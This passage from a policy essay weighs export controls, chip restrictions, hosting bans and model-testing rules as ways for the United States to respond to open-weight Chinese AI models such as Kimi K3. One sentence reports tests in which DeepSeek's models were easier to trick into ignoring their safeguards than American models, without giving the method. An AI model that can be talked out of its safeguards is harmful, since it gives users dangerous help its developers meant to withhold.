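A strict American law might merely send users to models from countries with weaker rules. In 2026, the arrival of Kimi K3 made this concern more pressing and set off the lobbying fight over open weights. The Manhattan Institute wants to respond to Chinese models mainly by giving Americans more open models of their own. It also cites tests in which DeepSeek's models were much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American models were.

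Export controls cannot solve this problem directly, because they govern what leaves the United States, not what Americans download from China. They can affect foreign models only by restricting something foreign developers need from the United States. Khawam argues that controls on open weights can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

Advanced chips are the most obvious of these. A government can count them, inspect shipments and require a license for each sale, and a chip, unlike a file, can't easily be copied. A shortage of chips makes it harder to train the next model and to serve it to many customers. It doesn't affect weights that are already public, and it matters less as smugglers find new routes, China makes better chips or developers learn to use fewer chips. In his November outline, Amodei supports three bills on hardware controls, according to Mowshowitz.

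Export controls could also prevent an American developer from publishing dangerous weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the rule exempted open weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. Once weights are public, American export rules generally treat them like other published software and don't restrict them. A license requirement would therefore have to apply before the first upload, and it would affect American users as well as foreign ones.

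Access to hosted models is another possible point of control. If foreign competitors use Claude's answers to train their own models, stricter account checks could slow them down. The order on Fable and Mythos shows a drawback of relying on nationality, because Anthropic had to cut off American customers too. Lawyers have questioned whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

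Import restrictions would be more direct. The government could forbid American hosts from selling Chinese models, although a ban on free downloads might fail in court. A ban on hosting would push many businesses to use more expensive models or run the weights themselves. It would also restrict a well-tested Chinese model more than an untested American one.

A better rule would require a test of any highly capable model that a large host offers in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Open weights make this easier because an evaluator can download and test a model without the developer's cooperation. Hosts could sell Kimi K3 if it passed, but would have to add safeguards or remove it if it failed. Like any duty on hosts, the rule would not apply to private copies.

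Only the government of the developer's own country can easily stop a model before publication. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chips. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could provide a quick warning about a dangerous model, but it would not give either government power over what the other country's developers publish.
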